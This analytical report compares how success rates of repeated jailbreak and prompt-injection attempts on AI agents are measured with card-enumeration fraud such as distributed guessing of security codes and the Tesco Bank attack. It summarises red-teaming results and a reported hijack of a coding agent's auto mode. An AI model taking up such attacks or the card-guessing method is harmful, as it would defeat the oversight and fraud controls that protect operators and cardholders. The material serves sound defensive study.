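The computer-use result is more extreme, because all 15 successes in 2,800 attempts (0.54%) were in one scenario. Attacks in that scenario succeeded about once in 13 attempts, while all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. The coding test had almost the same success rate per attempt, but its successes were spread over 13 scenarios. An operator comparing only these rates would think the agent was equally safe in both settings.

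A safeguard can look better or worse depending on whether one counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. Anthropic also ran the coding test with probes, which inspect the material an agent has fetched before the agent acts on it. On Opus 5, the probes cut successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18% and broken scenarios from 13 to 4. On Mythos 5, they cut successful attempts slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. That rise is probably chance, because there is no obvious reason a filter would open new weaknesses and a difference of three scenarios out of 40 is weak evidence.

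The attackers in these tests also had different advantages. In the computer-use test, Gray Swan's attacking program improved its attacks directly on the test scenarios. In the coding test, it had practised the same scenarios on earlier models, then used those attacks on Opus 5. It might have broken more than 13 scenarios if it had been able to practise on Opus 5 itself. In the browser test, professional attackers had ten attempts per scenario. They broke none on Opus 5 with the company's full safeguards switched on. Without those safeguards, they broke 11 of 129 scenarios on Opus 5 and 81 on Opus 4.8.

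### When further attempts add little

Franco recorded the step at which each successful attack first worked. The attacking program tried several versions of a message at each step, kept the promising ones and could take up to three steps. Just over half of the successes came at the first step (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on the later Fable 5.1). Franco concludes that more steps bring diminishing returns.

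That is true within the range tested, but the search was only three steps long. On Fable 5 the first step broke about 3% of requests, and the next two together broke about another 3%. Franco reports that the yield had fallen sharply by the third step, but three steps are too few to show whether it would have kept falling or levelled off. If it levelled off at 0.5% of the remaining requests per step, a hundred more steps would break about 39% of them. If it kept halving, those hundred steps would break hardly any. Zhang and colleagues gave their attack 100 attempts per request, and their success curves were still rising when they stopped.

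How soon extra attempts stop helping depends on the target model. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) drew nearly complete harmful answers from Llama 3.1 70B on 96% of requests within 10 attempts, so further attempts could add little. The more resistant gpt-oss-120B gave such answers on 40% of requests after 10 attempts, 74% after 50 and 90% after 100. A cap of ten attempts would have protected most of the requests on gpt-oss-120B but almost none on Llama.

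Franco's results also show that a newer model is not always harder to break. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5's rate was lower partly because it answered only 56% of the attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got an answer, the step-by-step search succeeded at similar rates on all three models, between 9.7% and 12.1%. Fable 5.1 was much weaker than Fable 5 against a single persuasive message, which is the easiest kind of attack to repeat. However, Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

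### Counting cost as well as attempts

Ten attempts with one attack method can take far more computation than ten with another. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore plot attack success against the total computation used by the target model, the attacker's model and the judge. They tested ten small open models with up to ten attempts per request.

On Qwen2.5 7B, attacks using ready-made templates succeeded on half of the requests after an average of 23 trillion calculations per request. A method that rewrites its message after each refusal needed 39 trillion to reach the same level, and one that optimises the message using the model's internal workings needed 400 trillion. After ten attempts, the success rate was 94% for templates, 97% for rewriting and 73% for optimisation. Templates therefore did nearly as well as rewriting, and needed a little over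 half as much computation to succeed on half of the requests.

The same measure can also compare models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models took more work to break by optimisation, with the 7B version requiring about 20 times as much as the 0.5B version. For template attacks, the difference was less than threefold. An attacker targeting a hosted agent would not pay for much of this work, because the operator runs the target model.

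*Beyond Attack Success Rate* proposes a simpler adjustment, in which a success counts for

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls to the target after the first and N is the maximum. Each call gives the operator another chance to notice the attack, which is a good reason to count them. But the penalty is mild, since a success that uses the whole budget still counts for 0.8. In the published results for the message-rewriting attack, every adjusted score is exactly 0.8 times the plain one (60% becomes 48%, for example), because the experiment always used all 20 rounds. The adjusted figure therefore says nothing about how early those successes came. A curve of success by number of attempts does, and an operator can compare it directly with a proposed limit.

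### Customer-service agents

Most of these tests use harmful requests or planted instructions, and few resemble a customer trying to talk a support agent into a refund. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Jingyu Zhang, 2025) tests that case more directly. Its benchmark has 100 scripted messages across ten kinds of service, including refunds, rebooking and billing disputes, each written to win a concession that the agent's rules forbid. Zhang sent them to five models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek v3.2. Two judging models scored each reply from 0 to 5, counting 4 or more as a success.

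Airline support was the easiest service to exploit, and DeepSeek v3.2 was the most vulnerable model. The large differences between services support the earlier assumption that one shop's agent may be much weaker than another's, even if both use the same model. A shop would do better to test its own rules than rely on an average.

The benchmark shows less about repeated attempts because Zhang scored only the first reply to each message. It doesn't measure how success grows with attempts, and it doesn't cover customers who argue back or open a new chat. The agents also had no tools, so a success means only that the agent promised a refund in writing. A real shop's payment system might still block the refund. The two judges were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so each also graded its own replies.

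In principle, the shop could easily test its own agent against retries. It would send each script a few hundred times, in fresh conversations, and record how often each one worked. One pass through 100 scripts is not enough to reliably detect the refund agent's error rate of one in 200, because an agent with that rate would get through all 100 without a mistake about 60% of the time.

### What a low score can hide

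A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist over time because developers can train against attacks they know about. Gray Swan, for example, gave each participating laboratory the attacks made on its own models. A later model may therefore do well on similar attacks without being much safer against new ones. The difference can be large. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, with methods adapted to each. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Anthropic says in its Opus 5 card that fixed sets can give "a false sense of security", and it pairs them with tests in which the attacker adapts.

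A fixed set of attacks also limits how many attempts a curve can cover. The newer injection test has about 40 attacks per scenario. An attacker able to make 1,000 attempts would have to invent more, and the published success rate after 15 attempts is weak evidence of how well those new attacks would work.

Near-duplicate attacks make a test look more thorough than it is. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact copies from their data, so two attacks that differ by one character count as two attempts. In the first competition, Zou and colleagues found clusters of almost identical messages that had worked across at least five scenarios and two models. If a model has learned to resist the idea behind such a cluster, a hundred versions of it will probably all fail, and the test will count them as 100 failed attempts even though the attacker tried only one idea.

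The judge used to decide whether an attack succeeded can distort the measured success rate in either direction. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unaltered requests to Llama 2, the 50% success rate came from a language model with detailed marking instructions. A trained classifier gave 80%, and a cruder judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave 100%. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at roughly 42%. Much of what the crude judge had accepted was incoherent text that contained no refusal. The error was larger for attacks translated into less common languages, where the same crude judge gave 96% and the stricter one 2.7%. In many of the supposed successes on one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

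To limit such errors, which add up over retries, Franco sent every apparent success to five judging models and required four to agree. For one attack on Opus 4.8, only 15.5% of the apparent successes met this threshold. On the attacks shared by all three models, the success rate for Opus 4.8 falls from 10.4% if one judge's vote is enough to 1.4% if all five must agree.

A strict panel cannot recover successes that the first judge missed, which probably makes Franco's rates too low. Hughes and colleagues had a related problem, because their attack on a request stopped when the automated judge wrongly reported a success. They later corrected these verdicts to failures, although further attempts might have worked. They believe this is why the curves for some models appeared to level off.

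The number and arrangement of attempts can change which attack succeeds more often. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on one model. The first got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the second got up to 25 and succeeded on 64%. When they allowed each attack five answers per request and cut the second from five parallel searches to one, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%.

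Zhang and colleagues note that an attack that fails on all 100 of their requests could still have a true success rate as high as 3.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also leaves uncertainty of this kind. Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test the agent in auto mode, which screens what the agent reads and blocks actions that look dangerous. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

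The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all 720 were independent, the same calculation would allow a true success rate of up to 0.5%, the same as the refund agent's, and an attacker with 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 72 independent attempts, and the true rate could be about 5%. Both rates apply only to attacks like those tested.

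On August 26, 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack tailored to Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that it succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a second attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate between about 15% and 95%. Even 15% is far above what the 720 failures would suggest, because Rehberger could look for a weakness that the 72 scenarios did not cover. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the agent was working as designed.

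## How attackers guessed card details despite limits on attempts

An operator that cannot make each attempt less likely to succeed can still limit the number of attempts. Banks lock a payment card after three wrong guesses at its four-digit PIN, so a thief with one stolen card is unlikely to get any money from it. Limits on attempts protected online card payments much less, because attackers could spread their guesses over many cards and websites.

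### Three tries at a PIN

There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. If the bank picks one at random, a thief who makes three different guesses has a 0.03% chance of finding it. A wrong PIN stays wrong, so the thief never needs to repeat a guess. Without a limit on attempts, the thief would find the PIN after about 5,000 guesses on average.

In practice, a thief can often make six guesses rather than three. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson (2012), in *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, explain that cash machines and shop payments use separate counters for failed guesses. A thief can therefore make three guesses at a cash machine and three more on a handheld card reader, which doubles the chance of success.

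Many customers also choose their own PIN, and some choices are much more popular than others. No list of real banking PINs was public, so Bonneau and colleagues estimated how people pick them. They measured how common dates, keypad patterns and other habits were in 1.8 million four-digit sequences from leaked passwords and 204,508 unlock codes from an iPhone app. They then asked US bank customers which of these habits they had followed, without asking for the PIN itself. Of the 805 who answered, about 64% had a random or nearly random PIN, often the one their bank had issued, and 23% used a date.

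| PINs and what the thief knows | Chance of success in 3 guesses | Chance of success in 6 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank assigns PINs at random | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| Customers choose | 1.44% | 1.94% |
| Customers choose, bank bans 100 common PINs | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Customers choose, thief knows the birth date | 5.52% | 8.23% |
| Same, with the ban | 5.11% | 5.63% |

A thief with three guesses is about 48 times as likely to find a PIN that the customer chose as one assigned at random. Letting customers choose would make little difference if the thief had unlimited guesses, because most chosen PINs are nearly as hard to find as random ones. With only three guesses, the thief tries the most popular PINs, so the customers who chose those are most at risk. Banning common PINs removes most of this weakness, unless the thief knows the customer's birth date.

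A stolen wallet usually contains the owner's birth date, since 99% of the people surveyed carried a document showing it. It may also contain several cards, and about a third of people with more than one card used the same PIN for several of them. Bonneau and colleagues estimate that a competent thief would be able to use a card from one in 11 stolen wallets, or one in 18 if banks banned common PINs.

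The limit applies to each card, so the total number of guesses grows with the number of cards. A gang with 10,000 stolen cards could make three guesses on each, or 30,000 in total. Even without knowing the cardholders' birth dates, it could expect to get into about 144 accounts if customers had chosen their PINs, or three if banks had assigned the PINs at random. No card would show more than three failed guesses.

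The PIN limit still works well because an attacker has to steal each card before guessing its PIN. A stolen card is like an account in the refund example, but very hard to get. User names and card numbers are much easier to get. *Protecting Financial Institutions from Brute-Force Attacks* (2008) notes that locking an online bank account after three failures hinders someone who wants that particular account, but that such rules "do little against the bulk guessing attacker". The rules also mean that anyone with a list of a bank's user names could lock out every customer by entering three wrong passwords for each.

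### The survey of 400 payment pages

Merchants decide which details their payment pages check besides the card number: the expiry date alone, or also the three-digit security code and sometimes the billing address. In *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (2017), Ali, Arief and colleagues at Newcastle University examined the payment pages of 400 of the world's most visited commercial websites. They recorded which details each page checked and how many wrong entries it allowed. Eleven sites revealed too little to be useful. Of the other 389, 47 used 3D Secure, a system in which the card's issuer checks the shopper's identity, for example with a password. The remaining 342 were open to guessing:

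| Details the site checked | Sites allowing up to 5 wrong entries | 6 to 10 | 11 to 50 | No limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date only | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Expiry date and security code | 23 | 238 | 28 | 2 | 291 |
| Expiry date, security code and address | 2 | 18 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| All 342 sites | 27 | 276 | 33 | 6 | 342 |

Most of these limits look reasonable to a single merchant. There are 1,000 possible security codes, so an attacker with ten tries at one site has a 1% chance of finding the right one. A limit of ten also leaves an honest customer plenty of room for typing errors.

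Better-known sites were more careful on average. *Does the Online Card Payment System Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (Ali, 2018), a doctoral thesis based partly on the same survey, reports that 21 of the 100 most visited sites used 3D Secure, compared with two of the 89 least visited. But one site in the top ten allowed unlimited guesses at the security code, and another checked only the card number and expiry date.

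### Why spreading the guesses worked

Cards are typically valid for up to 60 months, so an attacker who already has a card number needs at most 60 guesses to find the expiry date. Guessing the date and the three-digit security code together could take 60 × 1,000 = 60,000 attempts. But some sites checked the date alone, so an attacker could confirm it there before guessing the code on another site. This reduced the maximum to 60 + 1,000 = 1,060 attempts, and the average to about 531.

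Almost no single site in the survey allowed 1,000 guesses, but attackers could spread that many over several sites because each site counted only the failures on its own page. The 238 sites that checked the code and allowed six to ten wrong entries gave attackers at least 1,428 guesses in total, enough to try every code.

Stricter limits at each site would have protected far fewer cards than a single limit shared by all the sites. If all 291 sites that checked the code had allowed only four tries, an attacker would still have had 1,164 guesses, enough to try all 1,000 possible codes. Three tries per site would have allowed 873 guesses, enough to find the code for 87% of cards. A shared limit of ten tries per card would have protected 99% of cards.

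Ali and colleagues also suggest making every merchant check the same details, so that attackers can't guess them one at a time. If all 342 sites had checked both the date and the code and allowed ten tries each, an attacker could have tested 3,420 of the 60,000 combinations, or 5.7%. Most cards would be protected, but someone with 1,000 card numbers could still expect to find the details of about 57, and more if the sites reset their limits every day.

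The researchers tried the attack on their own cards. They recovered the expiry date and security code of all seven Visa cards, and made more than 11,000 guesses at security codes without hitting a central limit. They used the details to open a money-transfer account and send money to a contact in India. The contact had the cash 27 minutes after the researchers began opening the account, which they believed was too soon for the bank to reverse the payment. They reported only one such transfer, which is too few to estimate how often banks would have stopped one.

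Newcastle University's *Six seconds to hack a credit card* (2016), the press release that made the study famous, described an even faster attack. Its six-second figure is based on the attacker trying every possible value at once and getting each answer in about two seconds. But only 291 sites in the survey checked the security code without also checking the address. At one guess per site at a time, trying all 1,000 codes would take four rounds, or about eight seconds for the code alone. The six-second figure is therefore slightly too low, but eight seconds is still too short for a fraud team to step in.

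### Why Mastercard noticed and Visa did not

The attack failed on Mastercard cards because the network detected it after fewer than ten attempts, even when the researchers spread them over several websites. The Visa network did not detect it, whichever bank had issued the card.

A card network carries requests from every merchant, so it is well placed to count the failed attempts on each card. Ali and colleagues infer that Mastercard could do this because its network was globally integrated. They did not know how Mastercard's or Visa's network worked internally, or whether Visa could easily add a similar check. Ali's thesis lists only two Mastercards among the test cards, which is enough to show that central detection was possible, but not how reliable it was or how many honest customers it blocked.

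According to Fortune (2016), Visa replied that the research "did not account for the multiple layers of fraud prevention" in its system. Visa may be partly right, because a bank that watches for unusual spending might let researchers use their own cards but stop a stranger using the same details from another country. However, none of those layers stopped the transfer to India.

Issuers could probably have counted the guesses too. Ali and colleagues write that the issuing bank is not involved in each guess unless the merchant uses 3D Secure, but this seems inconsistent with their own description of a payment, where the issuer authorises or rejects the request. Visa suggested such counts in its 2017 bulletin, where it held issuers, acquirers and merchants "ultimately responsible" for preventing guessing attacks but did not list itself.

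A central count for each card would have the same gap as the PIN limit. Suppose a network blocks a card after ten wrong security codes. An attacker with the numbers and expiry dates of 10,000 cards could still expect to find about 100 codes. To notice this attack, the network would need to look for failures across many cards as well as on each one.

The study doesn't show whether the same attack would work today. The researchers tested a handful of cards, most of which expired by 2018, and Visa has since introduced new monitoring rules. Separate limits still add up to more guesses in total, but merchants may now check different details, and networks and issuers may combine their counts of attempts.

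### What merchants did about it

Two weeks after finishing their experiments, the researchers notified Visa and 36 of the largest affected sites. Staff at ten of the sites replied, all asking for more technical details. Four weeks later, 28 of the 36 sites had changed nothing. The other eight made these changes:

| Change | Sites |
|---|---|
| Started checking the billing address | 2 |
| Added longer delays after repeated failures | 2 |
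| Limited attempts per card to 100 in 24 hours (previously unlimited) | 1 |
| Cut attempts per internet address from 50 to 10 in 24 hours | 1 |
| Added a test for bots, later replaced by a limit of five attempts per internet address in 24 hours | 2 |

None of these changes could stop the attack while hundreds of other sites remained vulnerable. Checking the address may have helped attackers by letting them use those two sites to confirm it. The limit of 100 attempts per card would still let an attacker try all 1,000 codes at that one site within ten days.

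Limits per internet address can also miss attackers and block honest customers. Ali points out that attackers can change their address, and that many customers may share one because their internet provider sends their traffic through the same server. Counting attempts by card number avoids both problems, provided that the attacker is guessing the details of only a few cards.

Ali and colleagues did not know why most sites did nothing. One reviewer, in a blog post with the same title as the study, suggests that merchants had little reason to act. A site that attackers use only for guessing may never lose a sale or ship goods to a thief, because the attackers spend the money elsewhere, but stronger checks can drive away customers. Ali and colleagues cite figures from Adyen, a payment company, showing that up to 43% of shoppers in the United States and 55% in China abandoned a purchase when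 they reached the 3D Secure screen.

3D Secure stopped the guessing at sites that used it. The issuer sees every attempt made through 3D Secure, at any merchant, and Ali reports that it blocks further payments on a card after four invalid attempts. But an attacker could make the guesses at sites that didn't use 3D Secure. A merchant that adopted it would therefore protect its own sales but do almost nothing to protect the cards until most other merchants adopted it too.

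### The attack on Tesco Bank

In November 2016, a month before the Newcastle study made headlines, criminals attacked Tesco Bank, the banking arm of a British supermarket chain. The attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and lasted about 48 hours. In October 2018 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £16.4 million for failing to protect its customers. The FCA said the attackers stole £2.26 million and called the incident "largely avoidable".

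Ropes & Gray's *UK Financial Regulator Issues £16.4 Million Fine for Cyber Fraud* (2018), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that the attack affected 8,261 of the bank's 131,000 personal current accounts. Customers also incurred about £9,000 in charges and interest, and 668 of their direct debits went unpaid. The bank later reimbursed their direct losses. Tesco Bank (2018) said in its own statement that only 34 transactions had taken money from customers' accounts. If those transactions accounted for the whole loss, they would average more than £66,000 each, so the bank was probably counting something narrower than the FCA was.

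The attackers apparently used software to generate the numbers of real debit cards, without stealing any customer data. The bank had made this easier by issuing cards with sequential numbers. Nine digits of a card number identify the account, which allows a billion combinations. If the bank had assigned 131,000 card numbers at random from these, about one guess in 7,600 would have matched a real card. With sequential numbers, someone who knew one valid number could find others nearby.

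The FCA also criticised the bank's checks on each transaction. Kelly, Brady and colleagues (2018), in *Key Lessons From the FCA's £16.4 Million Fine of Tesco Bank*, explain that the authorisation system checked only that the expiry date was in the future, not that the month and year were correct. An attacker could therefore enter any future date instead of making up to 60 guesses to find the right one. The bank had also failed to block a type of contactless payment that it had never intended its debit cards to make.

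According to FIN (2018), a legal news site, the bank had also set up its fraud detection system to monitor accounts instead of individual cards, and the system missed transactions on cards that the bank had since replaced. Monitoring a whole account can help link attempts on several cards, but only if the system includes every card that can still be used for payments.

WilmerHale's *Final Notice in Tesco Personal Finance Plc* (2018) reports that Tesco Bank had received warnings about this type of fraud in November 2015 and September 2016, and had already seen fraudulent contactless payments on its own cards. Visa and Mastercard had both alerted their members. The bank blocked the relevant transactions on its credit cards but not on its debit cards.

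The bank's systems detected the attack quickly and sent customers texts in the middle of the night asking them to call about suspicious activity. But the financial crime team took 21 hours to contact the fraud strategy team, and nobody acted to stop the attack in the meantime. The strategy team then wrote a rule to block the payments from Brazil, but entered the euro's currency code instead of Brazil's country code. Nobody was monitoring the rule, so the bank took several more hours to discover that it wasn't working. Even after staff corrected it, some fraudulent payments got through, and outside experts found another coding error in the bank's original system. The fraud stopped only after senior managers learned of the attack and ordered a block on certain transactions.

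The bank's controls stopped about 80% of the unauthorised transactions, but the attackers could submit thousands over a weekend, so the rest still caused a loss of £2.26 million. The same block rate might be tolerable in a system that handles only a few suspicious payments. The delay increased the loss, because detection doesn't reduce an attacker's query budget until someone acts on it.

Newcastle University wrote in December 2016 that investigators believed criminals had probably used the distributed guessing method against Tesco Bank. The FCA's findings, announced nearly two years later, did not confirm this. They concerned generated card numbers and contactless payments, whereas the Newcastle researchers guessed security codes on merchants' websites. Both attacks exploited weak checks on guessed card details, but the Tesco case is not evidence that criminals used the study's method.

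Sequential numbering came under suspicion much earlier. Finextra's *Tesco Bank left itself vulnerable to fraud by using sequential card numbers* (2016) cites a Financial Times report that, within a month of the attack, the FCA was asking other British lenders whether they also numbered their cards sequentially. Visa's 2017 bulletin advised issuers to avoid sequential numbers and to vary expiry dates randomly. Unlike a limit on attempts, these precautions make guessing harder without blocking any honest customers.

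## What card networks do now and how well it works

Card networks, banks and merchants use several controls against enumeration, so an attacker who gets past one usually meets another. Each control changes at least one quantity in the refund calculation: an attempt's chance of success, its cost, its risk of detection, or the value of a success.

| Control | When a payment meets it | What it mainly changes |
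|---|---|---|
| Velocity limits | At checkout, and again at the issuer | Cost of an attempt |
| Bot checks | At checkout | Cost of an attempt |
| Enumeration scores | As the network passes on the request | Risk of detection |
| Extra authentication | Before the issuer approves | Chance of success |
| Tokens | When a shop or phone uses a stored card | Value of stolen details |
| Disputes | Days or weeks later | Value of a success |

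### Limits, bot checks and fees per attempt

An attacker can restart a velocity count by changing the identifier it tracks. To counter this, a merchant can keep several counts at once, for example by card, address, device and customer account, and block a request if any count is over its limit.

The attacker then needs a supply of every identifier. If identifier i costs a_i and allows m_i attempts, the identifiers add this much to the cost of each attempt:

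a₁/m₁ + a₂/m₂ + …

Suppose an address costs 2 cents and allows ten attempts, while a convincing fake device costs 10 cents and allows 20. Counting attempts by address adds 0.2 cents per attempt, and counting by device as well raises this to 0.7 cents. An attacker who finds one valid card in every ten guesses, the rate that Visa's 2016 figures implied, would then pay only 7 cents more per card. Finding a three-digit security code takes about 500 guesses on average, so it would cost $3.50 more. Extra counts also block more legitimate customers, because exceeding any one limit triggers a block.

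A spike in declines across the whole site can reveal an attack that uses each card once and keeps changing address, but it doesn't show which requests are guesses. The merchant's best response may be to make checkout stricter for everyone until the spike ends.

One way to do that is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, advises merchants that CAPTCHAs or limits on attempts "should thwart most attacks". That may be true of a crude attack on one shop, but Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) describes attackers who spread their tests over merchants worldwide and stay below the usual limits at each one. A CAPTCHA still adds to their costs, but only by $1 for 500 guesses if someone solves the puzzles for a fifth of a cent each.

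Visa also charges for some attempts. According to PayPal's *Fall 2025 Release Guide*, the fee in Europe for a zero-amount account check rose in April 2026 from €0.0032 to €0.0059 for domestic cards, and from €0.0425 to €0.06 for cards from other regions. If an attacker ran 300,000 checks on cards from other regions, the merchant would owe €18,000. The attacker pays none of this fee, but it gives the merchant a reason to stop the attack.

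Another fee applies when a merchant retries a declined cross-border payment more than 20 times in 30 days. It is only 0.25% of the amount, or a quarter of a cent on a $1 payment. An attacker who switches to a new card after each decline would avoid it.

### Scoring payments across the network

Visa Account Attack Intelligence searches the network's traffic for signs of enumeration. It gives online payments a score, which the payment company Solidgate describes as an estimate of how likely a payment is to be part of an attack. A score can combine many weak signs, so it may catch a request that breaks no single limit. Visa notifies the affected merchants and acquirers when it finds an attack and helps them block the worst attacks, according to its *Biannual Threats Report* (2025).

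The system also identifies cards whose details an attacker has probably guessed correctly. Visa alerts the issuers, which can then secure the accounts before anyone misuses them. This makes a correct guess less valuable to the attacker, even when the network was too slow to block it.

Visa reviews the likely effect on legitimate customers before it blocks traffic. Between July and December 2024, it declined more than 134.3 million transactions through blocks against various kinds of fraud. Visa does not say how many of these were genuine payments. If 1% were, it wrongly declined about 1.3 million payments in six months.

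### When blocking costs more than it saves

Even without a published rate of wrongly declined payments, one can estimate how high the rate could go before blocking did more harm than good. Enumeration leads to $1.1 billion a year in fraud losses, and Visa counted "hundreds-of-millions" of suspected attack transactions in half a year. If that means 300 million, or 600 million a year, the average loss per attempt is about $2.

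Wrongly declining a customer can easily cost more. Visa handles roughly a billion payments a day, worth about $15 trillion a year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Visa Joins Growing Alarm Over AI-Powered Risks* (2026), so the average payment is about $41. A merchant that makes a 20% profit on such a sale loses about $8 if the customer gives up. On these figures, blocking payments is no longer worthwhile once more than about one in five blocked payments is genuine.

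Whether a rule stays below that level depends on where the network applies it. Take a rule that catches 90% of guesses and wrongly blocks 0.1% of genuine payments:

| Share of payments that are guesses | Guesses blocked per million payments | Genuine payments blocked | Fraud avoided | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (an ordinary day) | 1,800 | 998 | $3,600 | $8,000 |
| 20% (a merchant under attack) | 180,000 | 800 | $360,000 | $6,400 |

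A strict rule for blocking suspicious payments loses money on an ordinary day but is clearly worthwhile during an attack. The network therefore does better to apply such rules to merchants under attack than to apply them everywhere. A merchant under attack may still object, because it loses the blocked sales, while most of the prevented fraud would have happened at other shops.

### Extra authentication and tokens

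3D Secure adds an identity check by the card issuer. Many merchants avoid it because they fear losing customers at that step, so the card networks have started to charge merchants that don't use it.

In October 2025 Visa raised its European fee on payments that use neither 3D Secure nor a token from 0.025% to 0.075%. According to PayPal, a 3D Secure request for most payments within Europe has cost €0.03 since April 2026, or €0.025 if the merchant supplies extra data. Counting only these two charges, a 3D Secure request at the standard price is cheaper than the Visa fee for payments above €40. On a €1 payment, the Visa fee is less than a tenth of a cent. The fee therefore gives merchants the least incentive to authenticate small payments, which suit card testers because cardholders are less likely to notice them.

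Mastercard has a similar scheme. PayPal's *Fall 2026 Release* says that Mastercard's fee for domestic payments without a token in the UK and Ireland will rise from 0.02% in January 2027 to 0.05% in April 2030. The fee will apply only to stored cards at first and will extend to guest checkouts in April 2028.

A token is a substitute card number that a network typically issues for use by one merchant or one phone. A payment with a token usually also needs a one-time code, so a thief who steals a token from one shop can't easily use it at another. Tokens protect stored card details well, but they do much less to stop guessing as long as shops also accept the real card number.

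Attackers can also try to obtain their own token. Visa reports that they use scripts to test thousands of card numbers by adding them to customer accounts at large online shops. Visa can demand extra authentication when a token request looks suspicious. Some attackers then contact the cardholder, pretending to be a bank or a delivery company, and ask for the passcode.

It is hard to measure how well these checks work because thieves can change when they spend. Visa's figures for fraud on new tokens cover only the first seven days after activation, so they leave out thieves who wait longer. This fraud fell by 29% worldwide in 2024, which Visa took partly as evidence that thieves were waiting longer. It suggested that issuers treat an old token's first payment as cautiously as a new token's.

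Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) reports a 9.6% fall in fraud with device tokens for July to December 2025, but does not state whether the same seven-day window applied. Some of that fall may also reflect fraud that moved to a later date.

### Reversing payments through disputes

A cardholder who finds an unauthorised payment can dispute it, and the issuer may then take the money back from the merchant through the network. The thief gets nothing if the merchant hasn't yet shipped the goods. Otherwise, the thief keeps them and the merchant usually bears the loss, so disputes protect cardholders better than they deter attackers.

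Chargebacks give merchants a reason to prevent fraud, since a small shop pays $15 to $30 for each reversal, according to Practical Ecommerce. But card testing with zero-amount checks leaves no charge to dispute, so the merchant pays nothing for reversals.

By Visa's count, consumers disputed about $11 billion of charges with US card issuers in one year, up from $7.2 billion in 2019. Some of them disputed genuine purchases, which the industry calls friendly fraud. Visa lets merchants contest such claims by sending issuers evidence about suspicious transactions. If a network trained its fraud detection on disputes alone, some genuine purchases would be labeled as fraud, and the labels would arrive weeks late.

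### The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program

Visa's answer to merchants with little reason to stop card testing is a programme aimed at their banks. The Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program replaced five earlier fraud and dispute programmes in April 2025. It monitors fraud and disputes together, and has a separate measure for enumeration:

enumeration ratio = enumerated authorisation requests / all authorisation requests.

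Both counts include declined requests. Visa expects acquirers to act before a merchant reaches 20% on this ratio and 300,000 enumerated requests in a month. *Practical Ecommerce* describes these as alternatives, but two payment companies say a merchant must reach both. One is Solidgate and the other is Checkout.com, in *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. On the second reading, the number of guesses needed depends on the merchant's size:

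| Genuine requests per month | Guesses needed to reach both thresholds | Guesses as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 75% |
| 1.2 million | 300,000 | 20% |
| 40 million | 10 million | 20% |

These thresholds allow large attacks. An attacker could make almost 300,000 guesses a month through one small merchant without reaching the limit. If one guess in ten gets an approval, that would yield almost 30,000 approvals. With 100 such merchants, the attacker could make nearly 30 million guesses a month. The programme puts pressure on merchants that tolerate very large attacks, and Visa has to catch smaller ones by other means.

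Visa charges the programme's fees to acquirers, which pass most of them on to merchants. Merchants with too much fraud and too many disputes pay $8 for each fraud report or dispute, after a grace period for a first offence. They have 15 days after notification to submit a plan for fixing the problem. Solidgate warns that a merchant can also lose its account.

It is less clear whether enumeration alone leads to a fee. PayPal told merchants in September 2025 that there were "No fines for enumeration ratio at this time". Checkout.com's page, which covers later changes, lists the same $8 fee for merchants that exceed the enumeration ratio.

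Even then, the fee applies to each dispute or fraud report, not to each guess. A merchant that received 300,000 guesses and 200 reports would pay $1,600, or about half a cent per guess. If cardholders reported 10,000 small test payments, the merchant would pay $80,000. An attack that used only zero-amount checks might add no fees. Charging for each enumerated request would give merchants a much clearer reason to stop the guessing. PayPal has built a tool that lets merchants track their position under the programme, but its description mentions only fraud and disputes.

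The duty falls on acquirers partly because Visa's rules govern the financial institutions in its system, while a merchant normally has its contract with an acquirer. The acquirer can insist on a bot check or close the merchant's account. It also sees payments from many merchants, so it can notice an attack spread too thinly for any one of them to detect. But an acquirer can also protect itself by dropping risky merchants instead of helping them improve.

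### Visa's reported results

Visa publishes figures on enumeration twice a year. The newest come from a November 2026 announcement by Visa (2026).

| Period | Attacks | Fraud losses from enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | Attempts up 22% on the previous six months | About $1.1 billion over a year |
| July–December 2025 | Visa blocked 13% more separate attacks | Down 16% on a year earlier |
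| January–June 2026 | Attempts up 35% on a year earlier; Visa blocked 200% more attempts than in the previous six months | Down 21.4% on a year earlier |

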